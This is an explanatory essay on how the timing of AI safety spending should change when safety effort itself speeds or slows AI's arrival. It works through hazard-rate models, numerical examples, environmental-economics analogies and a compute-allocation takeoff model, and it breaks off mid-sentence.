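# When Safety Work Changes the AI Arrival Date: Endogenous Timelines in Models of Safety Effort

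## What does it mean for the arrival date to depend on safety work?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. Much of it looks ahead to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, because a mistake with such a system might be impossible to undo. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a charity or government that funds safety research has to decide when to use its limited money and labour. Money saved this year can earn interest or pay to train people who will work later. Spending now adds to a body of research that stays more or less useful until someone needs it, which may happen before the savings are used.

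Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compared early and late labour. People working later see the danger more clearly, but choosing a direction, training researchers and building a movement are more valuable the earlier they happen. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) added that uncertainty about the date is itself a reason to work early, because if AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, and with diminishing returns each extra hour will do more good. Both papers treated the date as a fact about the world to estimate. Ord took it from a survey of experts whose median for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for probabilities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) still splits the problem into the probability of each arrival scenario and the good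 that effort would do within it.

### Arrival distribution, arrival hazard and safety knowledge

A planner might believe that transformative AI will arrive at the end of one of the next four years, with probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. These probabilities are the arrival distribution. The arrival hazard is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Here the hazard is 10 percent in the first year, 22 percent in the second (20 out of the remaining 90), 43 percent in the third (30 out of 70), and 100 percent in the fourth, because the example allows no later date. The distribution and the hazard contain the same information. The hazard suits someone living through these years, because by year three only the chance of arrival from then on matters to them.

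The planner also has enough money for two units of safety research. Research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, and the size of that stock when AI arrives determines the chance that things go well: 10 percent with no knowledge, 40 percent with two units, and 60 percent with three. Money invested for two years buys 50 percent more research, so the planner can buy two units in year one or wait and buy three in year three.

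| AI arrives at the end of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Arrival hazard | 10% | 22% | 43% | 100% |
| Chance of success, buying in year 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of success, buying in year 3 | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |

Buying at once gives a 40 percent chance of success whatever the arrival date. The patient plan's chance depends on the date. Weighting the chance for each date by that date's probability gives 1 + 2 + 18 + 24, or 45 percent, so the patient plan is better. If the distribution is reversed, so that arrival has a probability of 40 percent in the first year and only 10 percent in the fourth, the patient plan's chance drops to 25 percent. Buying at once is then much better, even though money, interest and research are the same in both cases.

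In the example so far, arrival is exogenous because the planner chooses when to buy research but cannot change the distribution of arrival dates. Arrival is endogenous when the date, or the distribution over dates, depends on how the planner allocates effort. Suppose the planner's actions delayed every possible arrival date in the original distribution by a year. The patient plan's chance of success would rise from 45 to 55 percent with no extra research, because its three units would now be ready in the scenario where AI had been due in year two. If the planner's actions instead brought every date forward by a year, the chance would fall to 30 percent. A delay would not help a planner who bought research immediately, because that planner's stock stays at two units after the first year.

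### The fixed-date benchmark

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) works out the exogenous case in detail. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The paper models a single funder who controls all the money that a community of donors has earmarked for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much on influence, and how much to keep. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people, and safe models that the funder's side controls. Influence is the degree of control over how others develop AGI, ranging from personal connections to the passing of laws.

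Three equations follow the three stocks, money $M$, research $R$ and influence $I$. A dot marks a rate of change per year.

$$\dot M = r(t)\,M - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R}\,R^{\alpha_R} + \lambda_R R$$

$$\dot I = c(t)\,x_I^{\eta_I}\,I^{\alpha_I} + \lambda_I I$$

Money grows at the rate $r(t)$ and shrinks by the yearly spending on research, $x_R$, and on influence, $x_I$. The exponents $\eta_R$ and $\eta_I$ are below one, so returns diminish. With Cook's guess of 0.3 for research, doubling a year's spending multiplies that year's new research by only 1.23. The exponents $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_I$ let an existing stock make further growth easier or harder, as when a field attracts talent or runs short of easy problems. A negative $\lambda$ means that a stock decays. Cook put the decay of research at about 3 percent a year and that of influence at 25 percent, which halves influence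 in under three years, as the developers whom the funder can reach lose ground to others. Influence also gets more expensive as more funders compete for it, which the factor $c(t)$ captures. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

Research and influence together make up preparedness, $S$:

$$S = \left(\gamma R^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

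Here $\gamma$ is the weight on research and $\rho$ says how well one stock can stand in for the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are perfect substitutes, and as $\rho$ becomes very negative the scarcer stock sets the limit, however large the other is. If AGI arrives at time $t$, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

$$Q(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l\,(S(t)-S_0)}}$$

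The constant $S_0$ is the preparedness at which the chance reaches one half, and $l$ sets how steep the curve is around that point. A little preparedness does almost nothing if the problem is hard, a middling amount does a great deal, and beyond that the gains tail off. The funder wants to maximise

$$U = \int_0^{\infty} Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt$$

This is the weighted sum from the four-year example, taken over a continuous range of dates. Here $p(t)$ is the arrival distribution, and the discount rate $\delta$ accounts for other disasters that would make the work useless. At the 2 percent a year that Cook and Corlouer chose, a success in 2100 counts about a fifth as much as one in 2022.

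The funder here has to choose a whole curve, the spending rate at every future date, and a dollar that goes out in one year is missing from every later one. Optimal control theory is the branch of mathematics for such problems. It attaches to each stock a shadow price: the amount by which one more unit of that stock, at that moment, would raise the final objective. Call the shadow prices $v_M$, $v_R$ and $v_I$. Along the best path the last dollar is worth the same wherever it goes:

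$$v_M = v_R\,\eta_R x_R^{\eta_R-1}R^{\alpha_R} = v_I\,\eta_I x_I^{\eta_I-1}I^{\alpha_I}c(t)$$

The left term is the value of a dollar saved. The middle term is the research that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the value of research, and the right term is the same product for influence. If the middle term were larger than the left one, the funder could do better by saving less and spending more on research.

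The shadow prices move over time, and the one for research shows where the arrival date comes in. In the simple case where research neither decays nor affects its own cost,

$$v_R(t) = \int_t^{\infty} p(s)\,e^{-\delta s}\,\frac{\partial Q(s)}{\partial R}\,ds$$

The value of a unit of research is the amount it would add to the chance of success at each later arrival date, multiplied by the probability of that date and summed over all those dates. This value falls as those dates pass. The probabilities $p$ are weights that the funder takes from a forecast, and they don't depend on any spending decision.

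Cook and Corlouer solved the system numerically and warned that their method does not always find the best schedule. They varied the median date for AGI and the difficulty of the problem. If AGI arrived that same year, the chance of success was 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case, with a flatter curve as the difficulty rose. The best average spending over 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital per year, was roughly as follows.

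| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 6–8 | 5–9 |

(The hard row has ranges because the post gives different figures in different sentences.) Donors at the time spent at most about 3 percent a year, hence the conclusion that they should spend more. Spending was split about evenly between research and influence. The hard row falls most sharply, probably because of the S-curve. A funder on the curve's flat lower end gains little from spending steadily. With decades to wait and capital growing at up to 20 percent a year, the funder can save now and spend enough later to bring the stock to the steep part, but a 2030 median leaves too little time for that.

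Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule raised the objective by 39 percent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by under 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median. A warning shortly before arrival, called a fire alarm, also had a large effect. If the funder learned the date six months ahead and could still spend a tenth of the money, the objective rose by 36 percent.

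These rates depend heavily on whether the funder values money left over after AGI. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing for it. An earlier toy model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also has a fixed arrival distribution but gives leftover money value, and its best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even with a median only a decade away. In a draft of that model without leftover value, the best spending was far higher each decade. Uncertainty about the inputs also lowers the best rate. When Cook drew nearly all the parameters at random instead of fixing them, the best constant rate was between 4 and 6 percent, though from few samples.

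As advice, the numbers are out of date. They rest on about 4 billion dollars of committed capital, and more than half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the post appeared. Cook said he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more" when estimating the parameters. Forecasts have changed too. In October 2022, the community median for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), members of the forecasting group AI Futures Project put their medians for a lesser milestone, the full automation of software engineering, between 2027 and 2030. The model has held up better than its inputs, as a clear statement of the best schedule when nobody can change the arrival date.

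### Letting the date move

Cook and Corlouer listed the fixed arrival date among their model's limitations. In the model, influence raises the chance that AGI goes well but doesn't affect when it arrives, even though a law that slows AI development is an obvious use of influence. They suggested two repairs. The easier one makes the length of the fire-alarm period depend on influence, which they expected to shift spending towards influence. The harder one replaces $p(t)$ with $p(t, I(t))$, an arrival distribution that also depends on accumulated influence, so that the funder can delay arrival. They made neither change because they judged the effect on dates too small to alter the results much, at least for early arrival. They thought it a worse limitation that the model leaves out safety research that other people pay for.

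The second repair is easier to write with the arrival hazard than with the distribution. Probabilities over all dates must add up to one, so lowering the chance of arrival in 2030 has to raise it somewhere else, and $p(t, I(t))$ does not say where. Let influence act on the hazard $h$ instead, and the rest follows:

$$p(t) = h(t, I(t))\,\exp\!\left(-\int_0^t h(s, I(s))\,ds\right)$$

The exponential is the probability that AI has not arrived before $t$. If the hazard stays at 10 percent a year, the chance that AGI has not arrived after five years is 61 percent. If influence holds the hazard at 8 percent over those years, the chance is 67 percent. Arrival at any later date therefore becomes a little more likely, even long after the influence has faded.

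Recent models also include a second hazard. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the danger depends entirely on whether the stock of preparedness is large enough at arrival. The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) instead models a takeoff period, when AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts in every field. An irreversible catastrophe may happen in any month of that period. The catastrophe hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which is a probability of $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. Lowering the arrival hazard gives more time before dangerous systems exist, but it leaves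 open how dangerous each month will be once they do.

Influence is one of four channels through which safety work can change the arrival date. The most direct is diverting resources from capability research, the work that makes AI systems more able. The AI Futures Project's proposal would require American companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute, or computing power, to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses 50 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, shifting compute to safety work delays capabilities only if the compute comes from capability research rather than from serving customers.

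Safety work can also bring arrival forward. A method for making a model follow instructions reliably may make it a better product and research assistant. The part of safety work that advances capabilities is called capability spillover. The AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. In projecting the rule's effect, it assumed that the required safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research would.

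Cook and Corlouer had in mind safety work that changes the arrival date through policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out principles for legislation to slow the frontier. One proposal is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the 60-day wait through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and got a 126-day delay in the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI).

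Finally, other developers may change speed in response to safety work, rules or each other. This racing response can go in either direction. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy, but estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted altogether.

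## How does the best schedule change when effort moves the date?

Influence, diverted compute, capability spillover and racing responses all change the arrival hazard, so one equation can cover all four. That equation must include the value of still being in the period before AI arrives, which Cook and Corlouer did not need.

### The condition for the best effort

Let $S$ be the stock of safety knowledge and $u$ the effort a planner puts into safety work. Effort costs $c(u)$ a year and adds $f(u)$ a year to the stock. The arrival hazard $h(t,u)$ may depend on the date and the effort. If AI arrives now, the chance of a good outcome is $Q(S)$. If it has not arrived by date $t$, the expected value of continuing with stock $S$ and making the best choices from then on is $V(t,S)$. A certain good outcome today counts as 1, so a cost of 0.01 is as bad as a drop of one percentage point in the chance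 of a good outcome today. The discount rate is $\delta$.

Take a short stretch of time $\Delta$. The planner pays $c(u)\Delta$. With probability $h\Delta$ AI arrives, and the planner gets $Q(S)$. Otherwise the planner moves on to a slightly later date with a slightly larger stock:

$$V(t,S) = \max_u\left\{-c(u)\Delta + h\Delta\,Q(S) + (1-h\Delta)(1-\delta\Delta)\,V(t+\Delta,\;S+f(u)\Delta)\right\}$$

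Write $V_t$ and $V_S$ for the rates at which $V$ changes with the date and with knowledge. The last value is then roughly $V + V_t\Delta + V_S f(u)\Delta$. Put that in, subtract $V$ from both sides, divide by $\Delta$ and let $\Delta$ shrink to zero. What remains is the dynamic programming equation:

$$\delta V = \max_u\left\{-c(u) + h(t,u)\,[Q(S)-V] + V_S\,f(u) + V_t\right\}$$

At the best level of effort, a little more of it neither gains nor loses anything. The derivative of the braces with respect to $u$ must therefore be zero, and this gives the rule:

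$$c'(u) = V_S\,f'(u) + h_u\,(Q-V)$$

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The first term on the right is the knowledge that effort produces, multiplied by the value of knowledge. In the second term, $h_u$ is how much the extra effort raises the arrival hazard, and $Q-V$ is what the planner gains if AI arrives now instead of later. When arrival is exogenous, $h_u$ is zero and the second term vanishes. The planner then compares the cost of research with its value, as Cook and Corlouer's funder does.

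The value of knowledge also looks familiar. If the hazard does not depend on the stock itself,

$$V_S(t) = \int_t^\infty h(s)\,Q'(S(s))\,\exp\!\left(-\int_t^s(\delta+h)\,dx\right)ds$$

This restates the earlier shadow price of research for a planner who has reached date $t$ without an arrival. In Gan's compute model, the danger extends over a takeoff period, and one more unit of knowledge lowers every later catastrophe hazard by the same proportion. The shadow value of knowledge is therefore the catastrophe hazard still ahead, which shrinks as the takeoff goes on.

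### What an earlier arrival costs

The sign of the new term depends on whether effort speeds or slows arrival and whether the planner would rather have AI now or later.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), safety work slows arrival because firms split scarce resources between speed and safety, so $h_u$ is negative. Capability spillover from safety work makes $h_u$ positive. Cook and Corlouer mentioned that $h_u$ could also be positive for a less obvious reason, because heavy spending on AI risk may draw attention to AI and attract investment in capabilities.

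The planner prefers to wait when the gap $V-Q$ is positive, meaning that waiting improves the odds enough to justify the delay. This lowers the marginal value of effort that speeds arrival by $h_u(V-Q)$ and raises the marginal value of effort that slows arrival by $|h_u|(V-Q)$. The gap is negative when discounting or other risks make waiting the worse option, and the planner then counts acceleration as a benefit of safety work.

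There are serious reasons why waiting might be worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that once a risky technology exists, halting technological growth does not remove the danger. In their model, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die each day. Suppose they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once is then better than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. When the launch date can be chosen and safety improves with time, Bostrom finds that waiting can be worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years.

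In Bostrom's model, a higher discount rate favours a later launch if life after superintelligence is longer but no better, because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. If life afterwards is also far better, a higher rate favours an earlier launch. The equation above gives no value to the years before arrival, so in it a higher discount rate always makes waiting less attractive.

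A planner may also be able to buy delay directly, for instance by campaigning for a waiting period. Let $a$ be the amount of slowing, with cost $k(a)$, and let the hazard fall as $a$ rises. The same derivation gives

$$k'(a) = -h_a\,(V-Q)$$

The planner should spend on slowing until the cost of the last unit of slowing equals the hazard it removes times $V-Q$. The value of knowledge does not enter this condition because slowing adds no knowledge. If $V-Q$ is negative, the planner should spend nothing on slowing.

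The condition leaves out one possible benefit of slowing down, which *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows how to include. Its model is mainly about going slowly to learn whether a technology is dangerous, but it can also include a rate at which a dangerous technology becomes safe, and that rate may be lower when the technology operates at a larger scale. If it is, slowing down makes the problem easier to fix as well as leaving more time to fix it.

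Slowing may mean losing profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate below full speed, and a catastrophe hazard begins when the leading firm's capability passes it. Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and their profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both moved only as fast as the threshold. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with the threshold if racing brings a hazard equivalent to more than 5 percent a year, the profit growth they give up. This is the slowing condition with lost profit on one side, except that the firms control the hazard of catastrophe rather than of AI's arrival.

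### A worked example

The inputs here are round numbers chosen to make the mechanism visible. The arrival hazard is 0.10 a year, so the average wait is ten years, and the discount rate is 0.02. Let $R$ be the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives now, so that $Q = 1-R$. Other people's work makes this risk fall by itself at a rate $g$ of 0.10 a year. ($Q$ now depends on the date as well as on the planner's own research, which does not change the rule.) If the planner does nothing more, the value of waiting is

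$$V = \int_0^\infty h\,e^{-(h+\delta)t}\left(1-R\,e^{-gt}\right)dt = \frac{h}{h+\delta}-\frac{h}{h+\delta+g}\,R = 0.833-0.4545R$$

The 0.833 is the value of a guaranteed good arrival, discounted over the random wait. Today's risk has a weight of only 0.4545 because much of it will be gone by the time AI arrives.

At $R = 0.5$, $V$ is 0.606 and $Q$ is 0.5, so the gap is about 0.106. Cutting this year's arrival hazard from 0.10 to 0.09 therefore raises the probability of success by about 0.1 percentage points. The gap shrinks as risk falls and reaches zero at $R \approx 0.31$. Below that level, the remaining risk is too small to justify an average wait of ten years.

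Now take a project that cuts risk by one percent of its level, from 0.500 to 0.495, and suppose the proportional cut lasts. It raises $V$ by 0.4545 × 0.005, or 0.0023. If it also raises this year's arrival hazard by $x$, it loses about $0.106x$. The project breaks even at $x \approx 0.021$, which would lift the chance of arrival this year from 9.5 to 11.4 percent. (This holds the gap at 0.106 all year. Allowing for the fall in risk during the year puts the break-even point at about 0.026.)

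This lets us check Cook and Corlouer's judgement that moving the date would matter little. If the project raised the hazard by 0.002, ignoring the change in date would overstate its value by about a tenth. If it raised the hazard by 0.01, the earlier date would cancel nearly half of the benefit.

The effect on timing is larger than the effect on any single project because the gap changes sign over time. As long as AI has not arrived, the example develops as follows.

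| Years without arrival | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if AI arrives now, $R$ | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Value of arrival now, $Q$ | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Value of waiting, $V$ | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gap, $V-Q$ | 0.106 | 0.057 | 0.016 | −0.017 | −0.066 |

Suppose that one unit of effort cuts risk by one percent of its current level, and that the cost of each further unit rises in proportion to the effort already made. The best effort is then proportional to the right side of the rule. The next table uses the best effort in year 0 under a fixed arrival distribution as a baseline of 100, and compares it with the best effort when effort raises or lowers the hazard. It assumes that total effort is small enough to leave $V$ roughly unchanged.

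| Years without arrival | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort does not affect the hazard | 100 | 82 | 67 | 55 | 37 |
| Each unit raises the hazard by 0.01 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Each unit lowers the hazard by 0.01 | 147 | 107 | 74 | 47 | 8 |

If effort doesn't change the distribution of arrival dates, the planner works hardest at the start, when there is most risk to remove. If the work speeds arrival, the planner starts at about half that level and does slightly more each year, because faster arrival is harmful in the early years and beneficial later. Work that slows arrival is most valuable at the start and worth almost nothing after ten years, when risk is low and further delay is harmful. Two kinds of research that reduce risk equally well can therefore be best done at opposite ends of the schedule.

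These conclusions are sensitive to the discount rate, for which Cook and Corlouer gave a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 5 percent. At 0.5 percent, the gap at $R = 0.5$ doubles to 0.208. At 5 percent it is −0.033, so the planner should not slow AI at all, despite an even chance of catastrophe. The rate at which risk falls matters just as much. If nothing reduced risk during the wait, the gap would be negative at every level of risk below certainty, because delay would only postpone the same risk.

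Avoiding an arrival today is also worth more if the planner will have better control over the date later. A planner who could fix the date exactly would wait about 11 years, until risk had fallen to 0.167. At that point, another year would lose as much to discounting as it gained in safety. Starting from $R = 0.5$, this plan is worth 0.669 instead of 0.606, so the gain from avoiding an arrival today rises from 0.106 to 0.169.

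### Does slowing AI make early safety work less valuable?

In the example, slowing AI's arrival makes early safety work less valuable. The value of removing a unit of risk now is the weight on $R$, $h/(h+\delta+g)$. Halving the arrival hazard $h$ to 0.05 lowers this weight by about a third, from 0.4545 to 0.294, because more of the risk would disappear anyway before arrival and the planner discounts the benefit over a longer wait. Slowing and early work are therefore partial substitutes here, so a planner who gets more of one needs somewhat less of the other.

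The slowing condition applies to the hazard at one moment, so a permanent slowdown can be harmful even when the condition is met. In the same calculation, the gap is positive at $R = 0.5$, so lowering the hazard now is worthwhile. But halving it permanently reduces $V$ from 0.606 to 0.567, because the slowdown continues even after risk has fallen so low that arrival would be better than waiting longer. Halving the hazard for five years before returning it to 0.10 raises $V$ to 0.617. This gain is about the same as from cutting today's risk from 0.50 to 0.476, and the temporary slowdown lowers the value of early risk reduction by only a fifth.

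Other assumptions would turn the substitutes into complements. The example assumes that early work loses importance as others make progress. But early work may gain importance instead, for example by training people who train others, which was one of Ord's reasons for starting early. The S-shaped success curve can have the same effect if early research does little until later research joins it. Suppose the contribution of early work to the chance of success grows at a rate $k$ per year. Its value is then proportional to $h/(h+\delta-k)$, and this rises when arrival slows if $k$ is greater than the discount rate. With growth of 4 percent a year, halving the hazard raises the value of early work by a third instead of lowering it by a third. (No contribution can grow like this forever, so the formula suits only small projects over limited periods.)

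The result can also reverse for long projects. Some research needs serial time, which is calendar time that extra staff cannot shorten. A project that takes ten years to have an effect is useless if AI comes in five, so a slowdown makes the work more likely to be ready in time. With the example's other numbers unchanged, halving the hazard raises the value of any project that takes more than about 8.7 years to have an effect, and lowers the value of quicker ones. A funder who expects a slowdown would therefore move money towards slow research, even if the total budget for early work went down.

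### Where the method comes from

Economists developed this way of handling a controllable hazard for pollution and natural resources. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. The loss can be temporary, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant, or irreversible, as when a society accidentally uses up a resource that has no substitute. Cropper called the irreversible case "tantamount to truncating the planning horizon". Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, examined an irreversible collapse whose risk depends on the concentration of pollution and never falls as the concentration rises. Reed had earlier shown how to turn such a problem into one without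 randomness, which optimal control theory can solve. The method weights each future year by the chance that the collapse has not happened yet, as the integral for $V_S$ does.

In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) considered a planner who does not know what level of atmospheric pollution will trigger a disaster. A planner who ignores this risk should move toward a single best pollution level from any starting point. One who accounts for it should hold pollution constant anywhere within an interval of levels, by emitting greenhouse gases only as fast as nature removes them. In *Endogenous discounting and climate policy*, Tsur and Zemel (2008) described how the chance of abrupt climate change adds to the rate at which society discounts the future. Because policy changes that chance, it also changes the discount rate.

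The cleanest comparison of fixed and controllable hazards is by Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*. Their manager harvests a stock of fish $s$, which grows by $G(s)$ a year, and sells each unit at a fixed price $p$. At some random time the system may shift to a worse state. Write $\lambda(s)$ for the hazard of this shift, $V_1$ for the value of the fishery before it and $V_2$ for the value afterwards. If $y$ is the harvest, then

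$$\delta V_1 = \max_y\left\{p\,y + \lambda(s)\,[V_2(s)-V_1(s)] + V_1'(s)\,[G(s)-y]\right\}$$

This is the AI equation with a different event, with $V_2$ in place of $Q$ and the fish stock in place of safety knowledge. The main difference is that harvesting changes the hazard only through its effect on the stock.

With no threat of a shift, the best stock satisfies $G'(s) = \delta$, meaning that one more fish left in the water adds as much to the stock each year as the money from selling it would earn in interest. Polasky and colleagues then varied whether the hazard is constant or falls as the stock grows, and whether the shift wipes out the stock or only slows its growth.

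| | Constant hazard | Hazard that falls as the stock grows |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | Harvest more | Ambiguous |
| Growth slows down | No change | Harvest less |

A constant chance of collapse encourages the manager to harvest more, because fish left in the water may be gone before anyone catches them. A landowner at risk of forest fire cuts timber sooner for the same reason. The condition becomes $G'(s) = \delta + \lambda$, as though the discount rate had risen by $\lambda$. If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the manager also has a precautionary motive to leave more fish, and either motive can be stronger. A constant chance of slower growth doesn't change the harvest before the shift, because the manager can sell the surplus fish at the usual price as soon as the shift comes. If a larger stock makes slower growth less likely, only the precautionary motive applies,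 and the manager harvests less.

In the ambiguous case, two threats with almost the same likelihood of collapse can push the manager in opposite directions, depending on how much the manager's own behaviour changes that likelihood. Polasky and colleagues illustrate their growth function with $G(s) = s(1-s)$, where 1 is the stock that the water can support without fishing. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the best stock is 0.475 with no threat, and a constant collapse hazard of 0.10 lowers it to 0.425. If the hazard is instead $0.09 + 0.04(1-s)^2$, which is still about 0.10 in the relevant range but falls slightly as the stock grows, the best stock is 0.46, still below the level with no threat. With a hazard of $0.08 + 0.08(1-s)^2$, which responds twice as strongly, the best stock is 0.49, so the threat makes the manager more careful.

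Later work found exceptions to the table. Ren and Polasky (2014), in *The optimal management of renewable resources*, derived a condition that determines whether the threat of a shift makes management more cautious or more aggressive. In their simulations, aggressive harvesting could be best for reasonable parameter values. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, review later work that adds learning, several users of one resource, and tipping points that affect each other.

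### How AI differs from a fishery

In the environmental models the random event is always bad. The fishery is worth less after the shift than before it, so anything that makes the shift less likely has some value. The arrival of AI might be good or bad, and $V-Q$ changes sign at a risk of 0.31 in the worked example. A cautious fishery manager delays the shift for as long as doing so requires little sacrifice, but a planner who expects AI to go well may reasonably want it sooner.

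A higher hazard also has opposite effects on the two stocks. A higher risk of collapse makes a fish population less worth preserving, because the collapse destroys it. Safety knowledge is useful when AI arrives, so a higher arrival hazard makes it more valuable. In the worked example, doubling the arrival hazard from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the value of early risk reduction from 0.294 to 0.4545. Applying the result that a fixed risk encourages people to use things up would therefore lead to the wrong advice about safety research, although the result might describe a company that expects AI to end its business.

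AI also has two stocks to manage. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, extends the environmental models with a stock of safety knowledge, which scales down the catastrophe hazard. Compute must be divided between building safety knowledge and advancing capability. A fishery manager's decision is simpler, since each fish left in the water both preserves the stock and reduces the danger. Fishery managers can also count the fish and watch how quickly they recover. Gan says nobody has measured how much catastrophe hazard a unit of safety research removes, and the value of $V_S$ depends on that amount.

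The largest difference may be that pausing does not by itself reduce the danger from AI. Fish stocks recover and pollution decays when the manager holds back, and a fishery can settle at a stock where the manager harvests only the yearly growth. In Tsur and Zemel's climate model, a pollution level that has not triggered the disaster so far is safe to stay at. AI capability does not decay, and a system that has caused no catastrophe this month could still cause one next month. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses with its capability above the safety threshold remains exposed to the hazard until safety catches up.

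## When does a month of delay reduce the risk?

A month of delay adds safety knowledge, which lowers the catastrophe hazard at every later date. It also adds a month of exposure to current dangers, because the developer keeps running its existing systems during the pause. Delay reduces risk when it removes more hazard later than it adds now.

### Waiting to launch a finished system

The trade-off is simplest for a superintelligent system that is ready to launch and stays switched off until then. If it turns out to pursue what its makers intend, humanity is safe for good, and if not, humanity dies out. Before the launch, other dangers such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics threaten extinction at a constant background rate of $b$ a year. Let $R(t)$ be the probability that a launch at time $t$ ends in catastrophe. The chance of a good outcome is then

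$$W(t) = e^{-bt}\,(1-R(t))$$

This chance keeps rising with $t$ as long as

$$-\dot R > b\,(1-R)$$

The left side is the drop in launch risk that another year of work brings. The right side is the chance that a launch now would have gone well, multiplied by the chance of losing everything during the year. If work lowers the launch risk by a constant proportion $g$ a year, then $-\dot R = gR$, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

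$$R^* = \frac{b}{g+b}$$

If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background rate is 0.1 percent a year, the threshold for launching is a risk of about 1 percent. Starting from a launch risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 39 years, which gives a 95 percent chance of a good outcome. With a background rate of 1 percent a year, the threshold is 9 percent and the best wait is 17 years. The same formula, with a discount rate of 2 percent in place of $b$, gives the launch risk of 0.167 chosen by the planner in the last section who could fix the date. If the background rate never falls below some fixed level above zero, launching eventually becomes the best choice, however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever means certain extinction.

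Someone who cares mainly about their own survival will launch sooner than is best for humanity. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year would accept a 9 percent launch risk, although humanity would do better if it waited until the risk was 1 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 6 percent could therefore trigger an immediate launch. The technique still reduces the risk if nobody can restrain the government, because the government would otherwise have launched at 9 percent within three years. It does harm only if a treaty or a change of leadership would have stopped that later launch.

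### A takeoff with a dangerous system already running

The finished system is harmless while it waits, whereas in Gan's takeoff model the developer is already operating a dangerous AI system and using it to build a more dangerous one. An index $F$ measures capability during takeoff, from 0 when AI has just automated software engineering to 1 when it outperforms top human experts. Time is measured in months.

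Compute grows at a constant rate $G$ whatever the developer does:

$$K(t) = K_0\,e^{Gt}$$

In the scenario it doubles every six months. The developer divides it into a share for customers, a share $x$ for capability research and a share $s$ for safety research. At full speed, these are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Capability then grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Gan sets $\varepsilon$ at one half, so a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The function $\phi(F)$ represents how much AI speeds up AI research. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Compute also grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff, which by itself multiplies speed by 2.8. Together, the two effects make research 28 times as fast by the end. Capability takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and about three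 more to cover the rest.

Safety knowledge $S$ grows according to

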